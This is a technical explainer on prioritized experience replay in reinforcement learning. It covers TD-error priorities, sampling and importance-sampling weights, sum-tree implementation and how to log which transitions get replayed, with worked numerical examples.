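# Prioritized experience replay and which past experiences get repeated reinforcement

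## What a replay buffer stores and what an update from it reinforces

Prioritized experience replay is a method for choosing which past experiences a reinforcement-learning agent trains on. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Many agents store their past steps in a replay buffer and repeatedly train on samples from it. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed sampling surprising steps more often, measuring surprise by the size of the agent's last prediction error on each step.

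Prioritized experience replay sets priority by the size of the prediction error, regardless of its sign, so it only sometimes makes agents dwell on rare high rewards, as it is commonly said to do. An outcome that falls short of the prediction by 1 gets the same priority as one that beats it by 1, and training on the shortfall lowers the agent's estimate. How much this matters depends on what the buffer holds and what a single training step does with it.

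### States, rewards and action values

At every step the agent observes a state (in a video game, the last few screens), takes an action, receives a reward and reaches the next state. The buffer stores these four items together as one transition. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state.

The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards discounted. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away counts for about 0.37. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the discounted total that follows from taking action a in state s. If these estimates are good, the agent can act well by picking the action with the highest Q-value.

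Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, improves the estimates one transition at a time. For a transition from state s to next state s′, with action a and reward r, it computes

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and then adds η · δ to Q(s, a), where η is a small learning rate. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The first two terms together are the target, and δ is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the target and the present estimate.

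An agent in a maze turns left at a junction, an action whose value it estimates at 2.0. The turn earns a reward of 1 and leads to a corridor where the best action has an estimated value of 3.0. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, so the TD error is +1.7. With η = 0.1, the estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.17. Training on the same transition again gives a smaller error, 1.53, and raises the estimate to 2.32. If the target stays fixed, each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the estimate reaches 2.97 after eight updates and never exceeds 3.7.

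The 3.0 in that sum is also one of the agent's guesses. Using a guess about the next state as part of the training target is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn before an episode ends, but a wrong guess about the corridor becomes a wrong target for the junction. When a neural network supplies the estimates, every adjustment of the weights also shifts the targets. The usual remedy is a target network, an older copy of the value network used only to compute targets. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) explains that the older parameters give the network a stable target and a reasonable number of training samples in which to fit it. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) notes in a footnote that the targets also depend on network parameters, but the gradient calculation ignores that dependence. The update therefore moves the estimate toward the target and treats the target as fixed.

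### Why agents keep their past

Learners in the early 1990s used each experience for one adjustment and then threw it away. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, called this wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as those that involve damage, are costly to obtain. Lin proposed experience replay, which stores each experience as a quadruple of state, action, next state and reward, and presents it to the learning algorithm repeatedly, as if the agent were going through it again.

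Part of the gain from replay was faster learning. With one-step bootstrapping, each update carries information about a reward back by only one state, so a single pass over a long path in its original order barely affects the value estimates for the first moves. Lin replayed whole sequences backward, which carries that information from the end of the path to its start in one pass.

Lin also identified two ways replay can go wrong. If the laws of the environment change quickly, old experiences mislead the agent. Even if those laws never change, repeating one experience too many times can spoil an estimate. Lin's example was an action that brings a large penalty 80% of the time and no penalty the other 20%. If the penalty is 1, the correct value is −0.8. But if the agent trains 20 times in a row on one penalty-free experience, at a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises to about −0.1 and the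 action looks almost harmless. Lin partly addressed this by limiting how much the agent replayed and varying what it replayed. The number of sequences replayed after each game fell from 12 to 4 during training, and they were drawn at random from the latest 100, with recent ones strongly favored. Replay was therefore selective from the start, but it selected experiences by age rather than surprise.

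Two decades later, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), DeepMind's system for learning Atari games from screen images, made the replay buffer standard. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes an agent that pools its transitions over many episodes and applies Q-learning updates to random samples from the pool. Schaul and colleagues give two reasons why deep networks in particular need replay. First, many popular gradient methods assume that training examples are independent, but consecutive game frames are nearly alike. Sampling at random from a large pool breaks up the runs of similar frames. Second, a network that trains only on the newest data quickly forgets rare events that would be useful later.

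### Eight replays per transition

DQN's buffer holds the last million transitions. For every 4 new transitions, the agent draws a batch of 32 from the buffer, with each stored transition equally likely (uniform replay), and makes one update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which refined how DQN computes its targets, kept these numbers, with γ = 0.99, a new copy of the target network every 10,000 steps and 50 million training steps. DQN also clips both rewards and TD errors to the range from −1 to 1, so bonuses of 5 and 500 points both count as a reward of 1.

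From these settings it follows that the agent trains on each transition 8 times on average. Call the size of the buffer N. In the usual design, which Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, describe as a circular store, each arrival pushes out the oldest entry, so a transition stays for exactly N further arrivals. During its stay the agent draws N/4 batches of 32, which makes 8N draws, and every draw picks this particular transition with probability 1/N:

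(N / 4) × 32 × (1 / N) = 32 / 4 = 8

Buffer size does not affect the average number of times a transition is replayed. A buffer ten times as large still gives 8 replays per transition, spread over a stay ten times as long. Changing that number requires changing the batch size or the interval between updates. Fedus and colleagues define the replay ratio as the number of updates per new transition, 0.25 for DQN, and point out that it stays constant when the buffer grows. However, a larger buffer holds older data. The oldest entry comes from a policy 250,000 updates old when the buffer holds one million transitions, and 2.5 million updates old when it holds ten million.

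The figure of 8 is an average, and individual counts vary around it even under uniform replay. Over eight million independent draws, each with a one-in-a-million chance of picking a given transition, the number of times that transition is replayed very nearly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 8. About 97% of transitions are replayed between 3 and 14 times, and roughly 1 in 3,000 is never replayed. A count of 13 is therefore not evidence of non-uniform sampling.

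The calculation also assumes a full buffer. While the buffer is filling, the same number of draws is spread over fewer entries, so the earliest transitions are drawn more often even without a priority rule. If training is already under way at step 50,000, a transition that enters then is expected to be drawn 8 × ln(1,000,000 / 50,000), or about 24, times while the buffer fills and 0.4 times afterward, which is about three times the average. In the Double Q-learning settings, the share of random actions falls from 100% to 10% over the first million steps, so these frequently repeated transitions come mostly from random play.

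### What a replayed update changes

Suppose the turn at the junction comes up in a batch 200,000 steps after it happened. The program then does three things.

1. It feeds the stored state to the present network and reads off the estimate for the stored action.
2. It feeds the stored next state to the target network, takes the highest action value there, discounts it and adds the stored reward.
3. It subtracts the first number from the second and adjusts the weights of the present network, so that the estimate for the stored action moves a little toward the target.

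The buffer stores nothing else from the original moment, so it has no record of the agent's estimates at the time or of why the agent turned left. Left may have had the highest estimate, or it may have been picked by the exploration rule, which makes DQN act at random on some share of its steps. The update is the same in both cases. It revises the estimated value of turning left at this junction, and it neither re-runs nor rewards the computation that picked left. The agent's next action doesn't affect the update either, because the target uses the action with the highest estimate from the target network. This allows Q-learning to learn off-policy, that is, from actions that the current policy did not choose.

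Behaviour changes only when the order of the value estimates changes. If turning right has a value of 2.6, four replays of the left turn bring its value to 2.58, so the agent still prefers right. The fifth replay reverses that preference. With a neural network the effects are less contained, because changing the weights for one state also changes the estimates for others. Lin contrasted this with a lookup table, where replaying a bad action does no harm to Q-learning because it makes that action's entry more accurate and leaves the other entries unchanged. In a network, many bad experiences in a row can make the estimates for other actions too low.

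A policy-gradient method uses the same event to change the agent's tendency to choose an action. Its network outputs action probabilities, and the update changes the probability of the sampled action in proportion to its advantage, meaning how much better the action did than a baseline estimate. If left and right each have probability 0.5 and left did better than expected by 1, a step of size 0.1 on the network's two output scores raises the probability of left to about 0.525. If left did worse by 1, its probability falls to about 0.475. The update has no target value at which it stops, so repeating it with the same positive advantage keeps moving the probability of left toward 1. Old data is also more of a problem than in Q-learning. Lin tested a forerunner of these methods, in which one network predicts how good a state is and a second scores the actions, and found that it worked best when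 it skipped every stored action to which the current policy gave a probability below 0.2. The Q-learning agent performed about equally well with cut-offs of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, but did badly with no cut-off. The two methods differ because the forerunner's first network estimates how good a state is under the current policy, while replayed old actions sample policies that the agent has since abandoned.

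The phrase "repeated reinforcement" can therefore mislead. Replaying a step moves its estimate toward the target, whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose the estimate for turning left at the junction has overshot to 4.5, while the corridor beyond is still worth 3.0. The stored reward is still +1 and the target is still 3.7, so the TD error is −0.8 and the update lowers the estimate to 4.42. Replaying this rewarded step would keep lowering the estimate, by less each time. Conversely, a step with a reward of zero raises the estimate whenever it leads somewhere better than the agent had predicted.

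### Where the idea of priority came from

If updates differ this much in how far they move an estimate, it makes sense to do the large ones first. This idea predates DQN and comes from planning, where an agent has a model of its environment and can update any state without acting. *Prioritized Sweeping* (Moore and Atkeson, 1993) developed it for agents that build the model themselves by counting how often one state follows another.

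Their algorithm keeps a list of predecessors for every state and a queue of states waiting to be updated. After each real step, the state the agent just left goes to the top of the queue. When an update changes a state's value, each predecessor gets a priority equal to the size of the change times the probability of moving from that predecessor into the state. If the value changed by 10, a predecessor that leads there 80% of the time gets priority 8, and one that leads there 10% of the time gets priority 1. The program then updates the next state at the top of the queue, and continues until the queue is empty or it reaches its update limit. After a surprising observation, the updates spread backward through the states that could have led to it. After an unsurprising one, the program goes back to the states already in the queue.

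In *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, the shorter conference version, Moore and Atkeson compared prioritized sweeping with Dyna, a planner that picks its updates at random, and allowed each method ten state updates per real step. In a maze of 4,528 states, prioritized sweeping needed 59,000 observations before 98% of its decisions were optimal from then on, while the best version of Dyna needed 245,000, about four times as many. In a maze of 117 states, prioritized sweeping was slower, needing 1,200 observations to Dyna's 900. When the environment randomly corrupted half of the agent's moves in the large maze, prioritized sweeping needed 200,000 observations and Dyna needed 310,000, only about one and a half times as many.

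Schaul and colleagues applied the principle of prioritized sweeping to agents that have no model. They prioritized stored transitions by TD error instead of the change in a state's value, and replaced the strict queue with random draws that favour large errors. The model in prioritized sweeping averages over everything that has followed a state, so one fluke in a hundred visits gets a weight of one in a hundred. But a stored transition records a single outcome, and if that outcome was a fluke, the agent trains on it each time it draws the transition. Both methods ignore sign. Moore and Atkeson's priorities already used the absolute size of the change, so a fall of 10 in a state's value raised the priority of its predecessors as much as a rise of 10.

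## Setting up prioritized sampling, step by step

The most direct way to adapt the queue from prioritized sweeping to a replay buffer is to store each transition's last TD error with it and always replay the transition with the largest error. Schaul and colleagues began with this greedy rule and tested it on the Blind Cliffwalk, an artificial problem in which the choice of what to replay matters a great deal.

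### The Blind Cliffwalk

The walk is a row of n states with two actions in each, one right and one wrong. The wrong action ends the episode with a reward of 0. The right action leads to the next state, except in the last state, where it earns the only nonzero reward, 1. The right action alternates from state to state, so nothing the agent learns in one state helps it in the next. An agent that acts at random reaches the reward with probability 2^−n, which is 1 in 65,536 for n = 16, the longest walk in the experiment.

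Schaul and colleagues removed exploration from the problem by filling the buffer in advance. They ran each of the 2^n possible action sequences until it ended, which gives 2^(n+1) − 2 transitions. At n = 16 the buffer holds 131,070 transitions, only one of which carries the reward. They then counted how many Q-learning updates, at a learning rate of 1/4, each selection rule needed to bring the mean squared error of the value estimates below 0.001.

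Uniform replay does badly here because it draws the rewarded transition only once in 131,070 updates on average. An estimate that starts near 0 needs 11 updates on that transition to come within 0.05 of its target of 1, so learning the last step alone takes about 1.4 million updates, and the values of all earlier steps depend on it. Schaul and colleagues compared uniform replay with an oracle that always picked the transition whose update would reduce the overall error most. The oracle's advantage grew exponentially with the length of the walk. The greedy TD-error rule also needed far fewer updates than uniform replay, even though it doesn't measure how much each update would reduce the overall error.

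In the Cliffwalk, the only reward is also the only large surprise, so prioritizing by surprise and prioritizing by reward select the same transition. The example therefore doesn't prove that the method favors rare rewards. If the walk ended in a penalty of 1 instead, that transition would start with practically the same priority.

The result also depends on the initial estimates. Schaul and colleagues used small random values. If every estimate starts at exactly 0, every unrewarded transition has an error of 0 and goes to the bottom of the queue. That includes the transition just before the rewarded one, which stays there even after the agent has learned that the next state is valuable.

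### Why greedy selection fails

A transition with a small TD error keeps its low priority because the program recomputes the error only when it replays the transition. Recomputing every error after each update would take too much computation. A stored error can therefore be badly out of date, and a transition whose error was small at first may drop out of the buffer before it is ever replayed.

Stale errors make noise much worse. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, and the agent has already learned its true value of 1. The buffer holds one lucky transition with an error of 9 and nine unlucky ones with errors of size 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the greedy rule replays the lucky transition more than 20 times in a row, until the estimate reaches about 9 and that transition's error falls below 1. By then the unlucky transitions have actual errors of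 about 9 each, but their stored errors are still 1. Bootstrapping adds more noise, because an error in the next state's estimate also contributes to the TD error.

Even without noise, greedy replay lacks diversity because neural networks reduce errors slowly. Transitions that start with large errors keep the highest priority for a long time, and the network overfits to them.

The random draws that Schaul and colleagues used instead give transition i the probability

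P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α

where p_i > 0 is its priority and the exponent α sets how strongly priorities count. At α = 0 the draw is uniform, and the larger α is, the closer it comes to greedy selection. The rest of the algorithm is a loop around this draw, and it has changed little since 2015: *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the same sampling and weighting formulas as the standard form.

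### Storing a new transition

A new transition has no TD error yet, so the algorithm gives it the largest priority so far, or 1 if it is the first transition. This makes the agent likely to replay it soon. After the first replay, the algorithm uses the transition's TD error to set its priority.

Even with the largest priority in the buffer, a new transition can wait thousands of steps for its first replay. Suppose the buffer holds a million transitions, the largest priority is 1, and the average sampling probability is that of a transition with an error of 0.01. At α = 0.6, the new transition is 100^0.6, or about 16, times as likely to be sampled as the average one. With DQN's batches of 32 every 4 steps, its first replay comes after about 8,000 steps on average, compared with 125,000 under uniform replay.

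Lee, Lee and Hasuo (2020) point out in *Predictive PER* that the running maximum used for new transitions never falls, while typical TD errors shrink as the agent learns. In the Atari game Seaquest, they found that the maximum was far above the median priority and stayed high even after the largest errors in each batch had begun to fall. A single early spike that raised the maximum from 1 to 10 would multiply every new transition's odds of being sampled by about 4 for the rest of training.

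Lee and colleagues' simplest remedy is to compute the TD error when an experience arrives and use it as the first priority. This prevented severe forgetting in two of their five test games, Battlezone and Robotank. In Tennis and Zaxxon it failed to prevent the forgetting or even made it worse, because errors can also spike later. It also requires an extra network evaluation per step and removes the head start for new experience. Their second remedy, which worked in all five games, was to keep every updated priority between 0.12 and 3.7 times a running estimate of the average absolute error. On this limited evidence, capping the maximum priority is the better remedy, and it preserves the head start.

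### Turning errors into probabilities

The most common priority is the proportional one, p_i = |δ_i| + ε, where δ_i is the TD error and ε is a small constant. Consider a buffer of five transitions with absolute TD errors of 2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01. With α = 0.6 and a negligible ε, the powers p_i^α are 1.52, 0.66, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.06, which add up to 2.74. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.55, 0.24, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.02. The first error is 200 times the last, but the agent draws the first transition only 24 times as often. At α = 1, the first transition would make up 74% of the draws instead of 55%.

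The alternative is rank-based priority, p_i = 1/rank(i), where the largest error has rank 1. With α = 0.7, Schaul and colleagues' setting for this variant, the same five transitions get probabilities of 0.36, 0.22, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.12. This distribution is flatter than the proportional one, and it gives the two transitions with equal errors slightly different probabilities because one has to rank above the other. Rank-based priority is less sensitive to outliers. If the first error were 200 instead of 2, proportional priority would give that transition 95% of all draws, while the ranks would not change. But ignoring the size of the errors is a weakness when one error really is far more informative than the rest, as in the Cliffwalk.

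Schaul and colleagues expected the rank-based variant to be more robust than the proportional one, but the two performed similarly on Atari. They suspected that DQN's clipping of rewards and TD errors had removed the outliers. Someone who trains without clipping may not get the same result, and has more reason to consider the rank-based variant or a cap on priorities.

The constant ε ensures that a transition with zero error can still be drawn. Schaul and colleagues state no value for it. *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) uses 10^−6. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues, 2022) writes the formula as |δ|^α plus a constant, so the exponent doesn't apply to the constant. With α = 0.6 and a constant of 10^−6, this reduces the numerator of P(i) for a zero-error transition from 0.00025 to 0.000001,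 about 250 times less.

Neither is much of a safeguard. In the million-transition buffer described above, the larger figure gives the transition 0.03 expected replays over its whole stay, compared with an average of 8. The agent would never again replay about 97% of such transitions. A designer can improve coverage by reserving part of each batch for uniform draws. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) ran the standard algorithm with a uniform share of 0.1%, which guarantees a transition only 0.008 expected replays. A share of 10% would guarantee 0.8.

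### Drawing the batch

Adding up a million priorities for every draw would be too slow, so programs that sample in proportion to priority usually use a sum-tree. This is a binary tree with the values p_i^α at its leaves. Every higher node holds the sum of the two nodes below it. In the five-transition buffer, the top node holds 2.74. The program picks a random number between 0 and 2.74, say 1.9, and works down from the top. The node above the first two leaves holds 2.18, so 1.9 falls in that branch. It exceeds the first leaf's 1.52, so the program draws the second transition. With a million leaves, each draw takes about 20 comparisons, and changing a priority means updating about 20 sums.

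Rank-based priorities need a sorted list, and keeping a million constantly changing errors in order took up most of the running time in Schaul and colleagues' early Atari experiments. They switched to a binary heap, a loosely ordered tree with the largest error on top, treated its array as if it were sorted, and sorted it properly only once every million steps. On smaller problems this did no visible harm. The finished version added 2% to 4% to the running time, and the sum-tree adds about the same, so speed is no reason to prefer either. The sum-tree's advantage is that it samples from exactly the distribution in the formula.

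Both versions spread each batch over the whole range of priorities. For a batch of 32, the program cuts the range from 0 to the total into 32 equal parts and takes one random number from each. The expected batch average stays the same, but the mix of high and low priorities varies less from batch to batch.

The same transition can still appear several times in one batch. With two independent draws from the five-transition buffer, 31% of batches would contain only the first transition, drawn twice. Panahi and colleagues suspected that such duplicates waste much of the batch, and tested sampling without replacement in a chain of 50 states with a reward only at the far end. Sampling without replacement helped when the agent kept its values in a table, especially when it also had to learn which way to move. With neural networks, the method had no clear benefit but mostly did no harm.

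The drawback of sampling without replacement is that a transition's chance of entering the batch is no longer proportional to P(i), so the correction in the next step becomes approximate. In the extreme case, a batch of five from a buffer of five contains every transition once, whatever the priorities. In a large buffer the difference is negligible unless a handful of transitions hold most of the priority.

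### Weighting the draws

Uneven sampling changes which values the estimates settle on. To counteract this, the algorithm multiplies each sampled transition's update by an importance-sampling weight:

w_i = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β / max_j (1 / (N · P(j)))^β

N is the number of transitions in the buffer, so N · P(i) is how many times as often the agent draws transition i as it would under uniform replay. For the first of the five transitions, N · P(i) is 2.76. With β = 1 and no division by the maximum, its weight would be 1/2.76, which exactly cancels the extra draws. With β = 0, every weight is 1, so the extra draws are not corrected.

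At β = 0.4, the weights before the division are 0.67, 0.93, 1.37, 1.37 and 2.37. Dividing by the largest gives 0.28, 0.39, 0.58, 0.58 and 1. Schaul and colleagues added this division for stability, so that weights only shrink updates and a rarely drawn transition cannot cause a huge one.

An implementer has to decide which transitions the maximum covers, and both options have problems. The most obvious choice is the whole buffer, as in the numbers above, but then the transition with the lowest priority has the largest weight. A single transition with zero error and ε = 10^−6 is enough to cut the weight of a transition with an error of 1 to 0.036 at β = 0.4. At β = 1, that weight falls to 0.00025 and learning practically stops.

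Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof divide each weight by the largest in the current batch. This avoids the collapse because transitions with almost no priority rarely appear in a batch, but they point out that it changes the expected update. In a batch of one, the only weight is also the largest, so it always becomes 1 and β has no effect. Larger batches have the same problem in a milder form, so setting β = 1 doesn't make the correction exact.

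Schaul and colleagues start β at 0.4 for proportional priority and 0.5 for rank-based priority, and raise it linearly to 1 by the end of training. They argue that bias matters most near the end, because early on the policy, the data and the targets are all changing anyway, so a little more distortion should do little damage. They also tested full correction from the start on a few Atari games, with rank-based priority. Compared with no correction, the agent learned more slowly at first, but it was less likely to settle prematurely on a poor policy and sometimes finished with higher scores.

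Noisy rewards weaken the case for starting with a low β. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof trained agents to choose between a safe action that always gives a reward of 2 and a risky one that gives 100 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. With α = 0.6 and β fixed at 0.4, the agent's average return over the whole of training was 1.02, about what it would get by always taking the risky action. The average was 1.71 at β = 0.7 and 1.98 at β = 1. When β rose from 0.4 toward 1 during training, the agent learned to take the safe action by the end, but the early bias held its average over the run to 1.59.

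Full correction does not make a high α safe either. The same study varied α at β = 1 in FrozenLake, a slippery grid where the reward was 100 for reaching the goal and −300 for falling into a hole. The average return over training fell from 11.7 at α = 0.1 to 2.8 at α = 0.6 and −4.2 at α = 1. Results varied a good deal between runs, but the drop from α = 0.1 to α = 1 is well outside that spread. A likely reason is that the weights can only correct for transitions the agent draws, so they cannot make up for those it hardly ever draws.

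### Updating the network

The program now computes a fresh TD error for each transition in the batch. In the version built on Double Q-learning, the current network chooses the best next action and the target network estimates its value. The program multiplies each error by its weight w_i, and the product determines how far the update moves the estimate.

Probability, weight and error together give each transition's expected push per draw, P(i) · w_i · |δ_i|, before the step size comes in. For the five-transition buffer:

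| Absolute TD error | Probability | Weight | Expected push | Push under uniform replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.310 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.047 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |

Under uniform replay, the first transition contributes 4 times as much to the average update as the second, because its error is 4 times as large. With prioritization, it contributes 6.6 times as much. The agent draws it 2.3 times as often, and the importance-sampling weights partly offset this. In general, a transition whose error is x times as large contributes x^(1 + α(1 − β)) times as much, which here is 4^1.36. As β rises to 1, the exponent falls to 1 and the ratio returns to 4, although the agent still draws the first transition 2.3 times as often.

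Every push in the prioritized column is smaller than its uniform counterpart because dividing by the largest weight scales the whole update down. Schaul and colleagues note that this division shrinks the average update further as β rises, much like a gradual cut in the step size. Anyone who changes the β schedule therefore also changes the effective learning rate, and should check whether that explains any improvement before crediting the correction.

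The step size itself also needs to be smaller. Batches full of large errors produce large gradients, so Schaul and colleagues cut it to a quarter of the baseline, from 0.00025 to 0.0000625, after also trying the full value, a half and an eighth. More recently, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof tuned the learning rate separately for each method and game in MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. The best rate for prioritized replay was half the best rate for uniform replay in Breakout and Seaquest, and a quarter of it in Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders. In Asterix and Freeway that was the lowest rate they tried, so the best value may be lower still. Comparing the two methods at the same learning rate puts prioritized replay at a disadvantage.

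Frequent small steps may also have a separate benefit for neural networks. A gradient is reliable only near the current weights, so one big step on a large error can overshoot. Prioritized replay with importance weights splits that step into several smaller ones and recomputes the gradient before each. Schaul and colleagues argue that this is why the sampling and the correction work well together, but they report no experiment that isolates the effect.

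The settings for α come from the same coarse search on a handful of Atari games, which covered α = 0 and values from 0.4 to 0.8. The search gave α = 0.6 for proportional priority and 0.7 for rank-based priority. These values have become defaults in environments very different from Atari, where the FrozenLake results suggest starting lower.

### Refreshing priorities and dropping the oldest

After the update, the program stores the new absolute TD errors as the priorities of the 32 sampled transitions. The other 999,968 keep their old priorities, even though the update to the network has changed their true errors too. Even the 32 new priorities are slightly out of date, because the program computed those errors before it changed the weights.

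Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* (Pan, Mei and colleagues, 2020) compared the usual practice of refreshing only the sampled examples' priorities with refreshing every priority after every update. The usual practice could do much worse on a curve-fitting task and in Mountain Car, a control problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The Mountain Car test used a deliberately small network, in which every update disturbs many other estimates.

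Panahi and colleagues found hardly any benefit from recomputing priorities. In their 50-state chain, recomputing all priorities every 10 steps helped slightly when values were stored in a table and not at all with neural networks. With the full published algorithm, frequent recomputing hurt performance. In Mountain Car, recomputing combined with sampling without replacement did no better than uniform replay. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' Mountain Car result, which compared two forms of prioritization, because fresh priorities can improve on stale ones without beating uniform replay.

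Recomputing every stored error is largely impractical at full scale. Refreshing a million errors every 10 updates means evaluating an average of 100,000 extra transitions per update, compared with a batch of 32. Schaul and colleagues describe two options that need less computation. The first is a staleness bonus, which raises a transition's priority the longer it goes without a replay. The second is adapted from prioritized sweeping. When a transition has a large error, that error is added to the priority of the step just before it in the same episode. This reaches only the predecessor the agent experienced in that episode, whereas Moore and Atkeson's method covered every known predecessor of the state.

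In the standard design, a full buffer drops its oldest transition first, whatever its priority, so a high priority makes a transition more likely to be sampled but doesn't keep it in the buffer longer. Schaul and colleagues suggest that priorities could also guide which transitions to erase, but they warn that erasing a transition is more final than sampling it rarely and would need stronger protection for diversity.

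The average number of replays per transition therefore stays at 8 under DQN's settings, and prioritization only redistributes them. If the five errors in the example never changed, the first transition would be replayed about 22 times while in the buffer and the last about once. In practice, replaying a transition tends to shrink its error, while updates on other transitions can raise it again. The actual count depends on how the error changes over time, but the buffer stores only the latest priority.

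## Finding out which experiences are replayed most

A standard prioritized buffer doesn't count replays, so finding out which transitions were replayed more or less often than the average of 8 times requires logging each replay during the run.

### What to log

For each stored transition, the program should keep five numbers next to the priority, and write them to disk just before it overwrites the transition:

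- the replay count, meaning how many times the transition has appeared in a batch
- the summed weighted error, a running total of w · δ over those appearances that keeps the sign of δ
- the age at first replay, in environment steps since the transition arrived
- the source policy, meaning which version of the network was acting, whether the exploration rule overrode it, and whether the transition came from somewhere else, such as a demonstration
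- the replay count that uniform replay would have produced

These add 20 MB to a buffer of a million transitions, at four bytes each. The weights and errors should be the values used in the update, after any clipping and after dividing the weights by the largest weight.

A transition's expected replay count under uniform sampling takes almost no computation. After every update, the program adds the batch size divided by the number of stored transitions to a single running total. The expected count is how much that total grew while the transition was in the buffer, even if the transition arrived before the buffer was full.

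A second baseline separates the effect of priority from chance. In *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling*, Fujita (2025) keeps an expected replay count for each transition and compares it with the actual count. After every batch, the expected count grows by the transition's current sampling probability times the batch size. Fujita simulated uniform replay across 1,000 runs, with a buffer of 20 transitions and batches of 4. Each transition should have been replayed about 4 times, but by chance some were replayed more than 10 times and others never. This baseline requires updating the expected count of every stored transition after every batch, although Fujita suggests updating only once every few batches.

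Fujita also used the comparison to block transitions that had been replayed more often than expected. In a prioritized version of Double DQN, this raised the final score in 8 of 10 Atari games, but only one of the gains was statistically significant. Random variation in replay counts may therefore have little effect on the agent's performance.

### Why the count alone misleads

The table tracks five transitions in the buffer described earlier, which holds a million transitions and where a transition with an error of 0.01 has the average sampling probability. It assumes α = 0.6, no importance-sampling correction, a learning rate of 0.1, values stored in a table, and no outside influence on each transition's target. In the last two rows, the estimate stays at 0.

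| Transition | First error | Replays during its stay | Sum of signed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.01 | 8 | at most 0.08 |
| Unexpected reward of 1, the same every time | +1 | 36 | +9.8 |
| Expected reward of 1 that never comes | −1 | 36 | −9.8 |
| Coin flip between +1 and −1, won | +1 | 127 | +127 |
| Coin flip between +1 and −1, lost | −1 | 127 | −127 |

The coin flips have by far the highest replay counts, but a win and a loss together leave the estimate unchanged. The auditor can't see this from the signed sum of errors for one transition, because a stored win has a positive error every time. The auditor has to combine the sums for all transitions with the same state and action, or for similar states if a neural network supplies the values.

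The correction weights are another reason to distrust the count. With full correction (β = 1), each draw of a coin flip gets about a sixteenth of the weight of a draw of the learned transition, so the coin flip's 127 draws have about the same total weight as the learned transition's 8.

### How a transition's replays change over time

The agent can learn from the unexpected reward in the second row. At first it draws this transition about once every 8,000 steps, and each replay reduces the error by a tenth. As the error shrinks, the agent draws the transition less often, replaying it 10 times in the first tenth of its time in the buffer and only 9 times in the whole second half. The errors at each replay add up to 9.8, and multiplying this by the learning rate gives 0.98, the total amount by which the replays have raised the estimate.

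The surprise then passes to the preceding step after a delay. Suppose that step earns no reward. On its first replay, the agent still values the next state at almost nothing, so the step gets an error of, say, 0.01 and a matching priority. Its second replay comes about 125,000 steps later. By then the agent has replayed the rewarded step about 12 times and values it at about 0.72. The preceding step's error jumps to about 0.7, and the agent starts to draw it 13 times as often. The same delay can recur at every earlier step. In the log, a wave of replays moves backward through the episode and stalls wherever a priority is out of date.

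A transition with a low first error may never get a second replay. In the example buffer, an error of 0.0001 gives an average of 0.5 replays over a full stay and a 60% chance of none. Such transitions can be common. Lee and colleagues found that TD errors on Atari cluster near zero, so many transitions have almost no chance of being drawn.

Experiences that are rarely replayed can still be important. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026) argue that crucial steps in a long task, such as unlatching a door or grasping a tool, may have low errors early in training because the value of the final reward has not yet propagated back to them. A low replay count can therefore reflect how little the agent knew when it first replayed the experience.

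A transition's replay count can also jump late in its time in the buffer. Lee and colleagues note that errors tend to spike on old transitions that the agent has not replayed for a long time, because the agent's estimates have changed since then. If one of these transitions is sampled, its new priority can be far above its old one.

The age of new transitions at first replay shows how early the maximal initial priority gets them replayed. This number is worth checking because implementations differ. The prioritized baseline that Sharony and colleagues ran gave new transitions a small default priority instead of the largest one so far.

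### Noise that never loses its priority

The coin flip in the table is an action that ends the episode with a reward of +1 or −1, each with probability 0.5. Its true value is 0. When the estimate is also 0, every stored win has an error of +1 and every stored loss has an error of −1, and more training cannot remove these errors. If the estimate drifts to 0.2, the errors become +0.8 and −1.2, and their average size is still 1. The average stays at 1 for any estimate between −1 and 1, so it does not show whether the agent has learned the value.

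Each flip has 100 times the error of a learned transition whose error is 0.01. At α = 0.6 the agent draws the flip about 16 times as often, and at α = 1 it would draw it 100 times as often. One flip in a buffer of a million does no harm. But if flips make up 10% of the buffer and every other transition has an error of 0.01, 64% of all draws are flips. Each flip is then replayed 51 times, and each learned transition 3 times. Full importance-sampling correction restores the balance between the updates, but flips still make up 64% of every batch.

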